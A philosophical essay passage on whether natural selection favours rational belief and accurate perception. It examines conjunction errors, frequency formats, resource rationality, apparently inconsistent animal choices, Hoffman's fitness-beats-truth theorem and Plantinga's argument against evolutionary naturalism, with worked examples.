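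Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people sometimes judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts. This is an error, because every Republican lawyer, for example, is also a lawyer. When a personality sketch made someone seem an unlikely lawyer but a likely Republican, people rated "Republican lawyer" as more probable than "lawyer". In the best-known version, from 1983, 85 percent of 142 students judged that Linda, a woman described as outspoken and concerned about discrimination, was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

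Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012), in *Rethinking Rationality*, stress that people make such errors under ordinary circumstances, even without fatigue, drugs or strong emotion. But Sosa and Galloway (2000), in *Man the rational animal?*, argue that a close look at the results casts doubt on the conclusions some philosophers drew from them. *Reason and Rationality* discusses objections about how participants understand the tasks. For example, someone who hears "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and so would be answering a different question, not making an error in probability.

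Participants' misunderstandings are a weaker explanation for the results of an experiment by Ross and his colleagues on beliefs that persist after the evidence for them is discredited. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. The experimenters then told them the scores were false and showed them the instruction sheet that had assigned the scores in advance. On a later questionnaire, people who had received high scores still rated their ability much higher than people with average scores did, and people who had received low scores still rated theirs lower.

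### Counting cases

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that many of these errors come from the form in which experimenters present the numbers. Our ancestors had no percentages, but they could remember how many times something had happened. If selection shaped a capacity for reasoning about chance, that capacity would have worked with counts.

In a standard problem, people estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. They are told that the probability of breast cancer is 1 percent, that the test detects 80 percent of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of women without cancer. Most people given this version answer far too high. The same problem can be stated in counts. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and 95 of the other 990 do too. Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, which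 is just under 8 percent. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students in 1995. The students reasoned correctly on 16 percent of the problems stated in probabilities and 46 percent of those stated in counts.

People also make the conjunction error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. Kahneman and Tversky found this themselves in 1983, when they asked about heart attacks among men in a health survey. When they asked for percentages, 65 percent of participants gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many men out of 100, 25 percent made this error.

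Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 articles on Bayesian problems in a 2017 meta-analysis. On average, about 4 percent of answers were correct when the problems used probabilities and 24 percent when they used counts. Most people still fail with counts, and the improvement does not show that evolution equipped people to reason with them. The counts already include how rare the disease is, so the solver only has to divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95, whereas the version with probabilities requires Bayes' rule. A calculation with fewer steps would be easier for any reasoner, whatever its evolutionary history.

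### The cost of thinking

Another way to explain errors is what Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call resource-rational analysis. It defines the rational method as the one that gives the best results once we subtract the time and effort it takes.

Suppose an animal must choose between two places to look for food, and the food is on the left 70 percent of the time. It can't calculate the odds, but it can recall a past case at random and go where the food was then. It will go left 70 percent of the time and find food on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of its trips. If it recalls three cases and follows the majority, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. If each trip takes ten seconds and each recollection adds one, the animal finds food 3.00 times per minute by choosing a side at random, 3.16 times with one recollection and 2.83 times with three. Recalling more than one case never does better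 than recalling one. Under the best strategy available, the animal therefore goes to the worse place on 30 percent of its trips, which an observer who ignored the time spent on recollection would call irrational.

Resource-rational explanations can be too easy to produce, because a theorist who is free to choose how much errors and time matter can make almost any mistake look sensible. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues addressed this problem in experiments published in 2018 by setting the penalties for errors and time themselves. They studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to an initial guess. As the theory predicts, people moved further from the starting number when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. But a method can make the best use of limited time and still produce false beliefs, so resource rationality can show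 that people reason sensibly without showing that their conclusions are true.

### Choices that only look inconsistent

Economists often call choices rational if they are consistent. Consistent preferences are transitive, so an animal that prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A, and they don't change the ranking of existing options when a new one is added. Biologists ask instead whether choices maximize fitness. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* distinguishes two ways selection could produce inconsistent choices. Selection might favor them directly, or they might be a byproduct of something else it favored. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) describes the byproduct case, in which selection favors rules that perform well overall but may give bad results in particular situations.

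In 2014, John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston modeled an animal that maximizes its long-term rate of energy gain. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, their finding that selection can favor inconsistent preferences depends on the assumptions that the options available now indicate which ones will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to eat from the others.

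A simplified example with both features shows how a cycle arises. Suppose an animal gains one unit of energy per minute from ordinary foraging, so it forgoes one unit for each minute it spends on a particular food. It sometimes finds two of the following foods together.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Net gain | Chance that it remains after each minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
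| B | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 11 | 1 | 10 | 1/2 |

If the animal finds A and B, whichever it leaves will disappear. It should eat B, because 7 is more than 6.

If it finds B and C, eating C first gives 10, and B will be gone. Eating B first gives 7, and after two minutes there is a one-in-four chance that C is still there, which adds 2.5 on average. That makes an average total of 9.5, so it should eat C first.

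If the animal finds A and C, eating C first again gives 10. Eating A first is better because it takes only one minute, so C is still there half the time and the animal gets 6 + 5 = 11 on average.

The animal therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Adding C can also reverse its choice between A and B. It takes B when it finds only those two, but when it finds all three it should take A first, because C may still be there afterward. If B took one minute to eat instead of two, the cycle would disappear, because the animal would do best to eat B first whenever it found B with A or C.

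The economist Herbert Gintis said in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that there was nothing anomalous or surprising in the 2014 results. He thinks the choices seem inconsistent only because the description leaves out some of the options. In the example, the animal is choosing between C alone and A with an even chance of C afterward, not between A and C, and it always takes the prospect with the higher average gain. The model is therefore no evidence that selection favors irrational choice in Gintis's sense, but it shows the risk of calling an animal irrational before working out what it is choosing between.

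Biologists have reported that honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds change their choices when an extra option appears. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* tested whether differences in how well fed the animals were could explain this effect, using starlings. Adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices, but the effect disappeared when the experimenters kept the birds equally well fed with and without it. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that even an option an animal never takes can act as insurance against a run of bad luck, so the animal may safely take a risk that it should otherwise avoid.

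Some animals make choices that reduce the food they get. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings preferred an option that was less likely to produce food if it came with an immediate signal of whether food was coming. They couldn't use the signal, so they got less food. The experimenters calculated that the same preference would increase the birds' gains if they could act on the information, as a predator does when it abandons a chase after seeing that the prey will escape. Selection could therefore explain the preference, even though it was a mistake in the laboratory.

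Even in humans, inconsistent preferences are hard to establish. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider Tversky's 1969 experiment and argue that there is no unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences. One difficulty is that people's preferences vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone ranks three options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Over many days this person chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The totals form a cycle, although the person's preferences were transitive every day.

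## Interface theory and the fitness-beats-truth theorem

Stich's toad mistakes BB pellets for food, and we can call this a mistake because we assume we see the pellets as they are. Hoffman, who developed interface theory, thinks human perception deserves no more trust than the toad's. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he rejects the usual evolutionary argument for accuracy and says he now thinks that "perception is useful because it is not veridical". He argues that fitness and truth are different, and that an animal may leave more offspring if it spends less time and energy on perceiving.

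### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a photograph may be blue, square and in the corner of the screen, although the file has no color, shape or place on a screen. Someone editing the photograph needs the icon because she could not do the work by managing the voltages in the circuits. In interface theory, space and time are the desktop and physical objects are the icons. Prakash and colleagues wrote in 2020 that objects are codes that compress information about fitness payoffs into a form an animal can act on, and that we create objects when we look and discard them when we look away.

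The theory denies that a snake, as we see it, resembles whatever would harm us, but it doesn't deny that a world exists apart from us. It also gives nobody a reason to ignore a snake, since acting on an icon has real effects, just as dragging a file's icon to the trash deletes the file. Hoffman cites animal errors, such as male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles, but he means the theory to cover ordinary, successful perception as well.

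Loudness looks like a counterexample to interface theory because it preserves the order of sound pressures. Prakash and colleagues answer that people learn about sound pressure from instruments, which they read with their own senses and describe in their own concepts. On this view, the law of loudness relates two kinds of human observation, not an observation and the world itself. If that reply works, no experiment comparing perceptions with physical measurements could count for or against interface theory, so the case for the theory depends almost entirely on the argument from evolution.

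### The simulated competitions

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, made perceptual strategies compete in simple games. Two agents take turns choosing among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. An "exact" agent sees the quantities. A "simple" agent sees green if the food exceeds a threshold and red otherwise. Seeing exact quantities takes longer, so the simple agent chooses first, and each agent loses some of its payoff for every bit of information it uses.

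The simple agent's best threshold is 100/√3, or about 58, which gives it an average of 69.7 units when it chooses first. A random choice averages 50.5, and perfect knowledge would average 75.5. The simple agent therefore gets about three-quarters of the benefit of perfect knowledge from three bits, one yes-or-no answer per territory, while the exact agent uses about 20 bits. Unless information takes very little energy to acquire, the simple agents usually drive the exact agents to extinction. But every territory the simple agent sees as green does hold more food than any it sees as red, so this game favors coarse perception without favoring false perception.

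To test false perception, Mark and colleagues changed the payoff so that it peaked at 50 units and fell on both sides, as it might for a resource that harms an animal in excess. They also added two agents that each see three colors. The "ordered" agent's colors mark low, middle and high quantities. The "interface" agent's colors follow payoff, so it sees the same color for a quantity well below the peak and one well above it. The table gives the average payoffs, first when information reduces no agent's payoff, then when exact perception reduces the exact agent's payoff by 10 percent.

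| Strategy | Free information, against an interface agent | Free information, against an exact agent | Costly information, against an interface agent | Costly information, against an exact agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 64.46 | 63.43 | 58.01 | 56.97 |
| Interface | 61.77 | 60.83 | 61.38 | 60.44 |
| Ordered | 59.05 | 58.11 | 58.66 | 57.73 |

If information is free, exact agents take over the population, as expected from Blackwell's theorem. Interface agents take over once the exact agent's costs reach a little over 4 percent of its payoff. That threshold falls to 2.8 percent with 30 territories and to 0.5 percent with 30 resources in each territory. Ordered agents die out whenever interface agents are present.

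Most of the exact agent's cost comes from storing payoffs rather than from perception. The cost formula deducts points both for seeing quantities and for storing what each one is worth. At the higher cost level, the exact agent loses about 1.5 points for seeing and about 4.9 for storing a separate payoff for each of 100 quantities. An agent that stored only the position of the peak would lose almost nothing for storage. Even at this cost level, it would win, averaging about 62.9 against an interface agent, which averages 61.4 against its own kind.

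The interface agent's lead over the ordered agent needs a different explanation, since both see three colors and lose the same number of points for them. The ordered agent puts two boundaries on the scale of quantities, and the interface agent puts four, because it uses the same color for separate stretches. With four boundaries, the ordered agent would see five colors and could copy the interface agent's choices exactly, but the formula would deduct 0.60 points instead of 0.39. Scrambling the order therefore accounts for about 0.2 points of the gap, which is about 2.7 in the table. Selection could act on a difference of 0.2 in a large population, but nearly all of the reported gap comes from the number of boundaries.

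The psychologist John Hummel raised a related objection in *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, published by the Psychonomic Society. He argues that the simulations confuse perception with behavior, because in them what an organism sees amounts to what it does. Both organisms in the game he discusses have four colors, but the interface organism's colors already mark how good each option is, while the other's mark quantities whose worth it still has to work out. The 2010 model keeps perception and choice apart for the ordered agent, which sees yellow as between red and green but prefers it to both. For the interface agent, perception and choice nearly coincide, so a critic can describe its colors as a record of decisions about food rather than a false picture of it.

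Mark and colleagues say their simulations show that selection can drive true perception to extinction, not that it always does. They also list simplifications, including a world whose statistics never change and agents that never learn. Angelucci's *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* describes a model in which the world's statistics do change. Information that an organism gathered at a loss can then become useful later, and selection can favor partly accurate perception.

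### The theorem

The fitness-beats-truth theorem leaves out the resources needed to gather information. In the model of Prakash and colleagues, an organism has a set of possible percepts, a prior over the states of the world, and a payoff function f. It must choose among several options, each of which gives it a percept. Two strategies compete, and both start from the same percepts and posteriors.

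- **Truth** finds the single most probable state of the world for each percept. It looks up the payoff of that state and chooses the option where this payoff is highest.
- **Fitness-only** calculates the average payoff for each percept x, F(x) = Σ_w f(w) P(w | x), and chooses the option where this average is highest.

Suppose an animal finds a red berry and a brown berry. Berries of each color come in three kinds that the animal can't tell apart.

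| Berry | Payoff of the most common kind (probability 0.4) | Payoff of the second kind (0.3) | Payoff of the third kind (0.3) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Brown | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.6 |

An organism using the Truth strategy guesses that the red berry is the kind worth 10 and the brown one is the kind worth 6. It eats the red berry and gets 4 on average, because its guess about that berry is wrong 60 percent of the time. An organism using the Fitness-only strategy eats the brown berry and gets 6.6 on average.

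The main step of the proof is that an organism choosing the option with percept x gets F(x) on average, however it arrived at its choice. Fitness-only always chooses the largest F(x), so Truth can equal it but never do better. Prakash and colleagues then put the strategies into a game where two organisms choose in turn. When the two strategies favor different options, Fitness-only earns more than Truth against either kind of opponent. In a large population, Truth then goes extinct under the replicator equation.

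The 2017 manuscript of the paper also contains an estimate of how often this happens. It puts the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates at no less than

(n − 3) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of possible percepts. This is one-half for five percepts and about 98 percent for 100. The estimate ranges over all non-negative payoff functions, however irregular, and all priors with a continuous density. The abstract of the version that Prakash and colleagues published in 2021 makes the same general claim, that the advantage of Fitness-only grows with the number of percepts.

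The derivation of this number contains a mistake. It calculates the probability that both strategies prefer the same percept by dividing the n ways of agreeing by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of percepts. But those are pairs of different percepts, so none is a case of agreement. The result isn't a probability, and for two percepts it equals 2.

The bound also can't hold for every world. If only one state of the world can cause each percept, the strategies make the same choice for every payoff function, however many percepts there are, because there is nothing to average over. If each percept instead covers a huge number of states with unrelated payoffs, and no state is much more probable than the rest, the payoff of the most probable state is almost no guide to the average. The strategies then agree only about one time in n, and Truth loses even more often than the bound implies. Most real cases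 probably fall between these. If berries that look alike are about equally nutritious, the most probable kind is a good guide to the others, and Truth will usually choose well.

### What the theorem refutes

An organism can track the true state of the world without relying on a single guess about it. Suppose an animal keeps the whole posterior, giving probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the actual kinds of berry. It multiplies each probability by the payoff of that kind, chooses the brown berry and gets 6.6. This calculation defines Fitness-only, so the winning strategy, as Prakash and colleagues define it, relies on accurate probabilities for the states of the world. An animal that had learned only "red 4, brown 6.6", and did not know that berries come in kinds, would also get 6.6. The theorem gives no reason to expect selection to favor either animal over the other.

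The theorem therefore refutes the view that selection favors organisms that base their choices only on the most probable state in the posterior. The earlier example of the frog that leaves a pool that is probably suitable for its eggs shows why this is a bad policy. Prakash and colleagues chose the most probable state to represent truth because it gives the best chance of being exactly right, and they acknowledge that other measures of error lead to other estimates.

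The theorem does apply to real accounts of vision, since many models choose the most probable scene, and people see one scene at a time rather than a blend of possibilities. But the brain can still use its uncertainty about the scene when it decides what to do. A vision scientist can therefore keep the usual account of what people see and add that their choices take the other possibilities into account.

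Prakash and colleagues also say that the theorem holds when payoffs change, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoff function. This assumes that Fitness-only knows the new payoffs at once. If the value of the common red berry rose from 10 to 20, an animal with a posterior could recalculate the average for red as 8 and switch to red as soon as it learned of the change. An animal that had stored only the old average of 4 would have to eat more red berries to learn the new one. Dalla Riva therefore treats the theorem as a special case with a single task.

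### Whether payoffs preserve the world's structure

The theorem compares two strategies that share the same percepts, so it can't show whether those percepts preserve structure such as order. In 2020, Prakash and colleagues addressed that question by counting payoff functions. If there are n states of the world and m possible payoffs, there are mⁿ payoff functions. They exclude those in which no state earns the highest payoff, which leaves mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ. Then they count how many of these preserve a given structure.

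For order, the payoff has to rise or fall steadily with the state of the world, though it may stay level in places. With four states and four payoffs, a little over a fifth of the functions qualify. With ten of each, only about 1 in 67,000 does, and the proportion approaches zero as the numbers grow. Prakash and colleagues prove similar results for the following structures:

- permutation groups, which describe rearrangements of objects;
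- cyclic groups, which describe rotations;
- measurable spaces, which specify the events that can have probabilities.

They conclude that selection almost surely shapes our perceptions of these structures to be non-veridical.

They illustrate how payoffs shape perceptions with an imaginary creature that sees only two shades of gray. If a medium amount of food is best, the creature faces the same problem as the frog that must sort its four pools into two groups. It does best when one shade marks medium amounts and the other marks both small and large amounts, so the shades don't follow the order of the amounts.

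A third shade would remove the conflict, as a third category does for the frog, because the creature could see little, medium and much in their proper order and eat where it saw medium. When a payoff function doesn't preserve the order of quantities, selection therefore favors scrambled perception only if the creature can make few distinctions or if making more takes substantial resources.

The result for rotations is also weak evidence about whether an animal sees rotations correctly. A payoff function can preserve rotation only if payoffs themselves form a circle, so that one step beyond the highest payoff is the lowest. Numbers of offspring don't form a circle, so we should expect payoffs not to preserve rotations.

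Counting also treats all payoff functions as equally likely, including those that vary erratically. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice, and say that anyone who prefers another must derive it from the logic of natural selection. But physics and chemistry constrain payoffs before selection begins. Their own example is oxygen, which sustains human life only at concentrations between 19.5 and 23.5 percent. As the concentration increases, the payoff rises to a peak and then falls. With ten states and ten payoffs, only about 1 function in 1,400 has a single peak, even if we include those that only rise or only fall. The kind of payoff they present as typical in biology would therefore be rare if all functions were equally likely. The oxygen example does support the more modest claim that many payoffs don't simply increase with the amount of a resource.

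A critic might say that it is enough for payoff functions to preserve the world's structure approximately. Prakash and colleagues answer that a payoff function that nearly preserves a structure in the world will also nearly preserve countless structures that aren't in the world, so there is no reason to expect selection to favor the real one. This would be a good reply if payoffs were an animal's only contact with the world, but its senses respond to light, pressure and chemicals, which already vary in regular ways with what is around it.

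### What a percept would have to be true of

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argues that we can't call a representation inaccurate until we know what it represents. A rainfall map, for example, isn't inaccurate because it fails to show altitude. If the interface agent's colors represent payoffs and not quantities of food, they are accurate, and the games show only that accuracy about payoffs can beat accuracy about food. Cohen developed the objection in a 2015 commentary and returned to the dispute in *Evolution does not select for veridical perception* (2019), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports.

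Hoffman's side replied on Leiter Reports (2019) that payoffs, unlike states of the world, cease to exist if the organism does. They added that perception doesn't represent payoffs accurately either, because it only has to be good enough to beat the competition. Prakash and colleagues also argue that we can detect inaccuracy in a message without knowing what it means, because error-correcting codes detect corrupted messages without knowing their meaning.

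The comparison with error-detecting codes is weak, because these codes detect only whether a message changed on the way, so a false message that arrives intact passes. Something can also depend on an organism and still be real. Whether a mushroom is poisonous to humans depends on human bodies, but people can still be right or wrong about it. Still, the reply limits what Cohen's argument shows. Marr and Palmer claimed that we see surfaces and shapes as they are apart from us, and accurate perception of payoffs would not support that claim.

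### Whether the argument defeats itself

Hoffman argues from evolution by natural selection, which biologists discovered by studying fossils, finches and other objects in space and time. If these objects are only icons, it is unclear why anyone should trust the biologists' conclusions. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, counts self-refutation among the most serious problems with Hoffman's position.

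Prakash and colleagues reply that their argument needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory: variation, selection and retention. That core involves no assumptions about DNA or organisms. But it is not enough to show whether such a process produced human senses. The evidence that it did comes from observing organisms.

Hoffman could instead treat the argument as a reductio. Someone can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent without holding any of them, so he could assume ordinary biology and show that it conflicts with accurate perception. This would not be self-defeating, but it would show only that some belief in the set is false, not which one, and it would not establish that space and time are an interface.

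The theorems also depend on logic and mathematics, which Hoffman exempts from his skepticism. In 2023, the philosopher Jeffrey Bagwell criticized this exemption in arguing that Hoffman's skepticism is self-defeating. If selection for payoff makes the senses unreliable, Hoffman needs a reason to think that it left reasoning intact. He has one for simple cases, because an animal that ranked 4 above 6.6 would choose the wrong berry. But that reason does not clearly extend to proofs about what happens as the number of world states goes to infinity, since the students Wason tested struggled with a logic problem involving only four cards.

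Mathematicians also use their eyes to check proofs. Hoffman can reply that a reader only has to tell the symbols apart, whatever the ink is really like. But this reply assumes that perception reliably preserves at least some distinctions in the world, and a biologist comparing two fossils can rely on the same assumption.

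## Plantinga's argument that evolution and naturalism cannot be believed together

Critics accuse Hoffman of relying on faculties that his own theory gives him reason to distrust. Alvin Plantinga makes a similar accusation against everyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism. He set out the argument in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), replied to critics in the collection *Naturalism Defeated?* (2002), and returned to it in *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011).

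In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga argues against the combined belief that humans evolved and that nothing like God had any part in the process. He isn't attacking evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided to produce creatures capable of knowledge.

### The steps of the argument

Plantinga calls a faculty such as memory or perception reliable if the great majority of the beliefs it produces are true, and would still be true if circumstances were somewhat different. A thermometer stuck at 72 degrees isn't reliable, even in a city where the temperature is nearly always 72. His main argument uses R for the claim that our faculties are reliable, N for naturalism, and E for the claim that our faculties evolved as current theory describes.

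1. P(R | N and E) is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a defeater for R, which is a reason that makes it irrational to go on believing R.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for every belief that our faculties produce, including the belief in N and E.
4. Nothing can remove this defeater, because any argument for R would use the faculties in question.
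5. Therefore nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept N and E together.

Plantinga adds that evolution is the only account of life's variety open to a naturalist, so naturalism is self-defeating even on its own. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) reply that if current evolutionary theory failed, naturalists could look for a better scientific theory without contradicting themselves.

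The conclusion is about rational belief, so N and E could both be true even if the argument succeeds. The 1993 book also contained a preliminary argument that the combination is probably false, because R is nearly certain and N and E make it improbable. Plantinga treated evolutionary naturalism and traditional theism as the only serious options, with comparable probabilities before we consider R. Fitelson and Sober showed that these assumptions conflict. If the two views are equally probable and are the only options, the probability of R is the average of its probabilities on each view. If R has a probability of 0.2 on evolutionary naturalism and 1 on theism, the average is 0.6, which is not nearly certain. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga admitted that he had confused the unconditional probability of R with its probability given background knowledge, but said that the main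 argument was unaffected.

### Paul and the tiger

Selection acts on behavior, so P(R | N and E) depends on how beliefs and behavior are related. Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures much like us on another planet, and lists four ways their beliefs might be related to their behavior.

- **Beliefs don't cause behavior.** The biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the machinery.
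- **Beliefs cause behavior, but their content plays no part.** For a materialist, a belief is a structure in the brain. It has physical properties, such as how its neurons fire, and also a content, such as that there is water to the south. On this possibility, only the physical properties move muscles.
- **Content helps to cause behavior, but the behavior is maladaptive.** The creatures would leave more offspring without beliefs.
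- **Content helps to cause behavior, and the behavior is adaptive.** This is the common-sense view.

Plantinga argues that if content has no effect on behavior, selection can't favor true content over false, so R is improbable. Fitelson and Sober answer that two things can be correlated even if neither causes the other. The sickle-cell gene, for example, produces both anemia and resistance to malaria. If the same brain events produced both beliefs and actions, selection on the actions might also affect the beliefs, and we couldn't tell in advance how reliable the beliefs would be.

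Even on the common-sense view, Plantinga thinks reliability is less probable than it seems, because behavior depends on desires as well as beliefs. He imagines a prehistoric hominid named Paul who sees a hungry tiger and runs away. Paul may run because he believes the tiger is dangerous and wants to live. Or he may think it is a friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Or he may take the tiger's appearance as the starting signal for a race that he wants to win. Selection would favor running away in every case.

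Plantinga then combines these judgments. Write C for the claim that content helps to cause behavior. He puts C at 0.3 given N and E, since he can't see how content could affect behavior if a belief is just a brain structure. He puts R at 0.9 if C is true, as a concession, and at 0.2 if it is false. The weighted average is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41.

Plantinga stresses that these estimates are vague and says that changing them substantially wouldn't much affect the result. But he also notes that if C is as likely as not, the average rises to 0.55, which is not low by his own standard of less than 0.5. So the estimate depends on whether materialists can explain how content affects behavior.

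### A thousand beliefs

A materialist may object that a belief's content just is some of its physical properties, so content does affect behavior. Plantinga replies that those physical properties would cause the same adaptive behavior whether the content was true or false, so each belief is as likely to be false as true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, he says, the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

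The arithmetic is correct. The probability of at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹. But the probability is this small mainly because the calculation assumes that each belief is true or false independently of the others. The table shows how the probability changes if beliefs come in groups whose members are all true or all false. In every row, each belief still has a 50 percent chance of being true.

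| How the 1,000 beliefs are related | Probability that at least 750 are true |
|---|---|
| All independent | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 100 independent groups of 10 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 independent groups of 100 | 5.5 percent |
| One group | 50 percent |

Real beliefs probably lie between the extremes. Someone whose eyes locate one tree correctly will usually locate the next one correctly too, since the same mechanism produces both beliefs. Suppose we know nothing about a mechanism's reliability and treat every rate of true beliefs from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each belief then has a 50 percent chance of being true, but the chance that at least 750 out of 1,000 are true is about 25 percent.

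However, dependence doesn't make R probable. If each belief has on average a 50 percent chance of being true, no pattern of dependence can raise the probability that at least 750 out of 1,000 beliefs are true above two-thirds. To show that R is likely, a critic has to challenge the 50 percent figure.

### Whether truth affects fitness

Plantinga's figure of 50 percent rests on the claim that a belief's truth makes no difference to how adaptive it is. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, answer that Plantinga confuses what a belief makes someone do with whether doing it helps. A hominid who believes that a mushroom is harmless will eat it whether or not the belief is true, but if the belief is false, eating the mushroom may kill him.

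Plantinga asks how probable it is that a belief is true given that it is adaptive, so he could reply that he has already set aside the beliefs that kill people. But that probability depends on how often true and false beliefs each lead to adaptive behavior. Suppose half of all the beliefs that hominids might form are true, and that true beliefs lead to adaptive behavior 90 percent of the time and false ones 20 percent of the time. Then 45 percent of all the beliefs are true and adaptive, and 10 percent are false and adaptive, so 82 percent of the adaptive beliefs are true. If 1,000 beliefs were independent and each had this chance of being true, the probability that at least 750 were true would be over 99.9 percent, so assuming independence can make this probability very high as well as very low.

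Fitelson and Sober use a barometer to illustrate the logical point. Once we know that a storm is coming, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of rain, but a low reading is still a sign of rain. Similarly, once we know that a set of beliefs produces adaptive behavior, its truth may not make it any more likely to evolve, yet true sets may still evolve more often than false ones.

Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, argues that Plantinga's figure of 50 percent begs the question. If a tiger is present half the time, and the belief that a tiger is present is true only half the time, then the creature must form the belief as often without a tiger as with one. Plantinga would then be assuming the unreliability he sets out to prove. This objection holds only if tigers are that common. If they are present one time in ten, a creature that detects 90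 percent of them and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none will also be right in half of its tiger beliefs, although it detects tigers well. Still, Plantinga derives his 50 percent from the supposed irrelevance of truth to fitness, not from the rarity of tigers.

Marques Segundo also objects that Plantinga gives no evolutionary model. To predict that an unreliable mechanism will spread, a biologist would describe the available mechanisms, how much energy each requires, and how many offspring each yields. Plantinga shows only that a creature could survive with false beliefs. By the same reasoning, we should expect color vision not to evolve, since an animal could survive without it.

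The 82 percent figure in the mushroom calculation depends on the assumption that people who think food is harmless tend to eat it. Plantinga can deny such assumptions in two ways. He could argue that strange desires might make false beliefs useful, as Paul's do, or that a brain structure's content might have nothing to do with the behavior it causes.

### Desires that would make errors useful

The philosopher Stephen Law accepts that Paul's false belief could produce the right act. But in *Plantinga's Belief-cum-Desire Argument Refuted* (2009), he asks what desires would make an unreliable way of forming beliefs useful in general. Suppose a hominid reasons counter-inductively, expecting the opposite of what he has observed. He sees that people who eat stay alive, and concludes that eating will kill him. If he wants to die, he eats, and the error does no harm. But he also sees that people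 who hunt get food, and concludes that hunting will leave him without any. Because he wants to eat in order to die, he doesn't hunt, so the desire that made his first error harmless now leads him to starve.

Law finds the same problem with perception. If a creature's errors about what is in front of it are random, no fixed desire can correct for them. If it always mistakes tigers for rabbits, however, a fear of rabbits will save it from tigers. But Law also describes hominids who must cooperate to reach food, with one distracting a snake while another crawls along a ledge. Someone might do his part because he believes that a little man will give him a tickling stick if he walks along a white line and jumps after 15 seconds. The next time, the food is across a chasm, and the same belief and desire lead him over the edge.

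A sufficiently thorough set of errors would avoid these failures. Suppose Paul believes that a rabbit is near exactly when a tiger is, believes that rabbits have claws and eat people, and makes matching changes to all his other beliefs and desires. He would always act correctly. Law asks why selection would produce such a system. The most likely route is to evolve accurate perception first and then add machinery that swaps the contents of beliefs and desires, but that machinery would bring no benefit.

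Fitelson and Sober add that selection can spread only variants that occur. A machine gun might protect a zebra from lions better than running does, but zebras didn't evolve guns because no ancestral zebra had one. So Plantinga would have to show that schemes of useful false beliefs were available to our ancestors.

A simpler kind of error is easier to imagine evolving. Plantinga suggests that Paul might think every plant and animal is a witch and refer to each only as a witch of some kind, so that all his beliefs are like "that witch is coming toward me". If there are no witches, these beliefs are all false, but he avoids tigers as well as anyone. Law says that he hasn't refuted this version. Even so, Paul's beliefs are false only because they all include the idea of a witch. He is right that something is coming toward him, and from where. A similar flaw in our own faculties would give us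 reason to doubt whether there are witches, but not whether there are trees.

### What gives a belief its content

Plantinga also separates truth from fitness by arguing that a brain structure would cause the same behavior if it had a different content. According to Boudry and Vlerick, he compares content to a ball's being a birthday present, which isn't why the ball breaks a window. They object that anything can be a birthday present, whereas a brain structure can't have just any content. A key on an old calculator stands for 3 because of how it is connected to the rest of the machine. The calculator would still add correctly if someone swapped the labels on its 3 and 4 keys, but that doesn't show that the keys could mean just anything.

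Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, proposes that the behavior a belief causes limits the content it is likely to have. Suppose a belief is a brain structure that, combined with strong thirst, makes people walk five miles south. The belief is then much more likely to be that there is water five miles south than that there is water five miles north. If the only reachable water is to the south, people with this structure survive, and their belief is true. This holds even if the belief's content has no causal effect. Law presents such links only as a plausible suggestion, and allows that Plantinga might show that naturalism excludes them. The example also assumes the thirst, so it depends on Law's other argument, that strange desires couldn't make unreliable thinking work in general.

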